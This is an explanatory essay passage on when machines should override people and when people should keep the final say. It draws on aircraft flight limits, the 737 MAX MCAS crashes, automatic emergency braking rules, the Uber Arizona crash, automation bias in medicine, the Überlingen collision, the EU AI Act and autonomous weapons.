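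Both companies do limit what pilots can do with the controls. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's movements go to computers, which then move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces in which it flies safely. Airbus mostly uses hard limits and Boeing soft ones:

| Danger | Airbus, from the A320 onwards | Boeing 777 and 787 |
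|---|---|---|
| Banking too steeply | The aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees | The control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overpower it |
| Stalling | The computers hold the wing below its stalling angle even with the stick fully back | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can keep pulling |
| Overstressing the airframe | The computers stop the pull at about 2.5 g | A pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed the design limit |

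The Airbus figures apply when all the systems are working normally.

A hard limit lets a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full safe performance. To avoid hitting a mountain, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back, while a Boeing pilot has to pull hard enough to climb but not so hard that the wing stalls.

Supporters of soft limits reply that pilots occasionally need to exceed the limits designers set. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed in San Francisco. A limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, although the plane might not have fallen at all if a computer had limited its bank angle.

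Hard limits also make a sensor fault much more serious. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft didn't respond.

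Switching the limits off when the data look wrong creates the opposite danger. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. The crew then pulled the aircraft into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. "Do no harm" suits a system that pilots don't rely on, but they may come to depend on a limit that works on every flight.

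Too few accidents have depended on this difference to show which approach is safer. The choice depends partly on whether designers think pilots are more likely to pull too hard in panic or to need a manoeuvre nobody foresaw.

### How MCAS failed

Boeing preferred to leave pilots in full control, but it gave the 737 MAX an override that many pilots had never heard of. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted higher and further forward, so they tended to push the nose up at steep angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

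Each part of the MCAS design had a serious weakness. The trigger relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so if that sensor failed, MCAS would act on a false reading without checking it against the other.

Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. The stabiliser could move less than 5 degrees in total in that direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to push it to the end of its travel.

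The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Whenever the pilot corrected the stabiliser with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. If a pilot undid only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would move half a degree further towards a dive with every cycle, or 4 degrees after eight cycles.

MCAS was harder to cancel than pilots had reason to expect. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the column, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS. Pilots instead had to flip two cut-out switches between the seats. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed in its safety analysis that crews would recognise the symptoms within a few seconds and follow an existing procedure.

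On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They used the cut-out switches, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and completed the flight.

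Boeing then told airlines about the procedure, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches on 10 March 2019. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the electric power, MCAS acted again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. A way to cancel an override must also undo its effects, or the operator may be left with a machine that no longer responds.

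Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column. Pilots must also train for it. These changes prioritize doing no harm over the system's purpose, as the designers of Auto GCAS had done from the start.

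### Automatic emergency braking

Most people are far more likely to encounter an override in a car than in a fighter jet. Automatic emergency braking is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, so its record covers millions of drivers rather than a few hundred pilots.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such systems. Compared with cars without them, cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, and cars that also braked 50 per cent less often. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the ratio of the two figures would mean that only about 54 per cent of warned drivers responded properly in time. The estimate is rough because the two groups of cars also differed in other equipment.

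Newer automatic braking systems seem slightly more effective. A 2025 analysis by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Automatic braking for pedestrians was much less effective, cutting frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by about 9 per cent. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, can step out suddenly, and are often hit in the dark.

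These figures mostly describe how often a car hits something in front of it. Cicchino also found that cars with both warnings and automatic braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often. Some of those collisions probably happened when the car needed to brake and the driver behind couldn't stop in time, so the figure doesn't measure false activations alone.

Nobody has a good count of false activations, because a car that brakes needlessly without crashing usually leaves no police report. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. That is about one complaint for every 6,100 cars, but most owners who experienced the problem probably didn't complain. Designers need the false activation rate to apply the rule for choosing between acting and warning, and carmakers are best placed to collect it.

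### The American braking rule

NHTSA issued a rule in May 2024 that would require much more of these systems. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph without the driver's help, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes would also have to engage for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

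Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from 62 mph and 101 metres from 90 mph. The computer therefore has to start braking while the obstacle is still far away. This makes false activations more likely, because the obstacle looks small to the sensors and the driver has more time to brake or change lanes.

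Carmakers objected on similar grounds. The president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive. NHTSA accepted parts of the carmakers' petitions in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged. In January 2025, the group asked a federal court to review the rule, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

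On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving most carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the extension.

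Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary. The group found the decision confusing while the government was speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA's own estimate implies that a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, though the actual number is probably lower because some carmakers will improve their systems before they have to.

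The case for delay would be stronger if NHTSA knew how many false activations the stricter tests would cause. If data show these would be rare, the agency could keep the 2029 deadline for daytime braking at moderate speeds, which current cars seem to handle better, and extend it only for high speeds and darkness.

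## When a person should keep the final say

Automatic braking deals with a danger that designers can define in advance and that almost every driver wants to avoid. Many other decisions are less clear-cut, and laws and company policies often leave those to a person. Supporters of human authority argue mainly that people cope better with situations nobody foresaw, that some choices depend on values as well as facts, and that somebody has to be answerable for the outcome.

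### Watching for the unforeseen

People sometimes prevent an accident when a machine has a fault its designers missed, as a crew did on the Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX the day before it crashed.

That crew was flying by hand and could feel that something was wrong. A person who only watches a machine is in a weaker position. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automation is working, which is harder than it sounds.

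Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Skills fade too, especially the sense of when and how hard to correct. An expert who has spent a year watching may overcorrect like a beginner and make the plant oscillate. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

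Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. If the tunnel robot's cable catches on something, its computer will gradually add thrust to stay on course. The operator sees a steady course until the thrusters reach full power and the robot suddenly stops.

Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or giving them regular practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

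Later experiments support much of this. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 of them, ranked the designs in each experiment by how much the automation did, and correlated that ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse performance.

| Measure | Average correlation with the amount of automation |
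|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

Automation harmed takeovers most when it chose actions as well as analysing information. The correlation in that case was −0.90, though this figure seems to rest on only two experiments. It suggests that software that marks possible cracks does less harm to the tunnel operator's readiness than software that also decides where to go next.

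Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Earlier findings on drivers of partly automated cars are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Still, if a design depends on people taking over, it seems wise to leave them some decisions that the machine could make.

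### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to step in if it failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
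|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detect Herzberg, but the software keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and ignores her earlier positions after each change |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
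| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause so that false alarms could clear and the operator could take over in a real emergency. But even an alert person might need more than the 1.2 seconds left before impact to react, so the pause gave the operator control without enough time to use it.

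After the pause, the software still didn't brake fully, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent the crash. Braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores brake lag. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to avoid radar interference. In a later reconstruction on a test track, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it.

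The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding.

The same report describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made the job harder five months earlier by cutting the crew from two operators to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's test fleet had also driven the route about 50,000 times, which probably made an emergency seem unlikely. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that alerted the first operator if they looked away for several seconds.

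### Whether human corrections help

Even an attentive person with plenty of time can make a machine's decisions worse. Suppose a machine chooses between two options and a person can overturn its choice. Let A be the share of choices the machine gets right, c the chance that the person overturns a wrong choice, and f the chance that the person overturns a right one. The person corrects (1 − A) · c of all choices and spoils A · f of them, so the veto improves accuracy only if

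c/f > A/(1 − A).

The better the machine, the more discriminating the person has to be:

| Share of choices the machine gets right | How many times likelier the person must be to overturn a wrong choice than a right one |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a wrong choice does ten times as much harm as a needless veto, each figure in the right-hand column falls to a tenth of its value. A veto can therefore be worthwhile for preventing rare disasters, even if it lowers accuracy.

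*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust a machine's answer.

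Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, and the person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of them. They measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI, but when the person was better alone, it did 0.46 better than the person.

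Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The loss reappeared with newer AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

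The update also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which is a reason not to have a person check everything the machine does. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work this way may differ from the others in other ways.

Another possible cause of the losses is that few experiments let people learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that telling people how their decisions turned out could help them learn when to trust the AI. This would be difficult in jobs like tunnel inspection, where a misjudged crack may not cause trouble for years. The paper also notes that statistically combining independent judgements works well. An operator could record a judgement before seeing the software's assessment, and a formula could combine the two.

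### Doctors who follow wrong advice and ignore good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent even among very experienced ones.

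The study shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how often doctors are misled in practice, because the share of wrong suggestions was unusually high. The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a language model's wrong diagnosis in 25 to 31 per cent of cases when it gave its standard answer, and in 63 to 80 per cent when it listed possible diagnoses.

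Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

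The 2024 trial didn't test whether a physician's veto would improve the model's own diagnoses, but the formula gives an idea of what that would take. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 80 per cent of cases correctly. Even if the physician always replaced a rejected wrong diagnosis with the right one, they would have to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. If only 40 per cent of those replacements were right, they would have to be more than 10 times as likely.

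A veto is more promising when the person has information the machine lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that child-welfare hotline screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. A study of 62 judges described in *Man and machine* (2026) suggests that the best judges were better at picking out what mattered in the extra information they had. Such people might be worth consulting even if the machine is more accurate on average.

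### Choices that depend on values

Accuracy matters less when people disagree about goals. Suppose the inspection software estimates a 3 per cent chance that part of the tunnel lining will collapse within a year. Repairs would mean closing the tunnel and rationing a town's water for two weeks. Better sonar could improve the estimate, but someone would still have to decide whether avoiding that risk is worth the rationing.

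If the software reports only "no repair needed", its designers have already made that choice, perhaps without noticing. The operator can overrule the software but may not realise that its report contains a judgement about the town's interests. Reporting the 3 per cent separately would leave the choice to people.

It also matters which people have the final say. In the off-switch game, the person with the switch is the one whose interests count, but the tunnel's operator may live far from the town. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight concentrate too much on the judge or doctor who uses an AI system. It focuses instead on whether the people subject to a decision can understand, question and change it. By that standard, a right of appeal could be worth more than having an official approve every case.

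Human discretion can also introduce values that nobody would defend openly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in which judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. Removing the judges wouldn't solve the problem, because algorithms can be biased too. But the finding shows that when a person is left to make a value judgement, others need to be able to examine how they make it.

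The values argument therefore supports human authority over goals and acceptable risks more strongly than it supports a veto over every action. The town's representatives could decide once what chance of collapse justifies a closure. People would still have to decide cases the policy didn't cover.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, aviation has historically kept focusing on human responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

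The Uber operator fits this description only in part. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge the company. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the court that the operator's only job was to watch the road. The defence argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put the operator in the car alone.

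*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The difficulty of doing so would be a good defence for an operator who had been watching the road and had only the last 1.2 seconds to react. But the NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds means that this operator could probably have prevented the crash. It is still hard to see why the operator alone faced charges when Uber had disabled one safeguard, removed another and seldom checked the third.

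A person or company can be held responsible for a decision without having the final say when it is made. An engineer can be held responsible for a bridge that collapses years after it was built, and a carmaker can be held responsible for its software in the same way. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, while an approved car is driving itself, an authorised company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for it.

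Giving a person the final say can make responsibility less clear, because everyone else involved can blame them. It helps only if that person has the information, time and freedom to decide differently.

### The collision over Überlingen

Pilots on a collision course have no time to discuss who is in charge. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying towards the same point over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

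A controller in Zurich noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS and the Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller hadn't known what TCAS was telling the crews.

The Russian crew's documents were unclear about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, then clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

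TCAS has authority over the controller here, but the pilots normally still control the aircraft. The rule works because TCAS gives the two crews complementary instructions. If each crew decided for itself whom to obey, even a sensible choice could be fatal when the other crew chose differently. A fixed rule is therefore valuable even if the controller's plan would occasionally have been better.

The controller had been working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the warning equipment and the main telephone lines. A man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller in 2004. Unlike in Arizona, people who had arranged the work were held legally responsible when a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company in 2007.

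### From the driver's control to approved systems

Road law began by putting people in control. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Most European countries are parties to the convention, but the United States is not.

Countries have since loosened this rule in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet UN technical regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment therefore doesn't require an override or off switch in systems that meet the regulations.

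A further amendment, which took effect in July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The convention therefore no longer requires a person to be ready to take control of every car. Instead, national authorities have to decide whether a system is safe enough, so people exercise judgement when approving the system rather than while driving. That makes sense, given how long drivers can take to respond to a takeover request, but safety then depends on how strict the approval is.

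### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely.

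Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally adds a stronger safeguard by barring anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately.

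*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what real oversight needs. Overseers must know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. They also need to see its confidence and limits when they make a decision. Overriding it must not harm their careers, as it might if managers judged staff by the number of cases they closed. Officials who have to justify every override, but never have to explain why they accepted the system's output, will soon learn to accept it.

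The high-risk rules for uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

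### Decisions to use force

The case for human authority is strongest when the decision is whether a machine should kill someone. That decision involves values, someone must be accountable for it, and it can depend on details that nobody foresaw. But a person with a veto may still fail to prevent a mistake.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery. The operators could have declined to fire, but they had little time and poor communications with other units. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

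In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so even rare misclassifications would put friendly aircraft at risk. Besides a button to withhold fire, the operators needed independent information about what was in the air.

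The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each target. Commanders may exercise that judgment beforehand, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those protecting a ship from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle individually.

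This flexibility is reasonable for a ship under missile attack on the open sea. It is more worrying for a weapon that searches for people in a town, where a commander's advance judgement could be out of date within minutes if someone surrenders or a family walks into the area.

Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Talks in Geneva under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The agreement leaves open whether the accord would be binding. Any one of the convention's 128 member countries can block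 new rules because the convention works by consensus.

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on preventing or limiting machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. A rule that only required an operator with a veto would have permitted the attack on the Tornado. To prevent a similar mistake, the rule would also have to specify what the operator must know about the target and how much time the operator must have to refuse.
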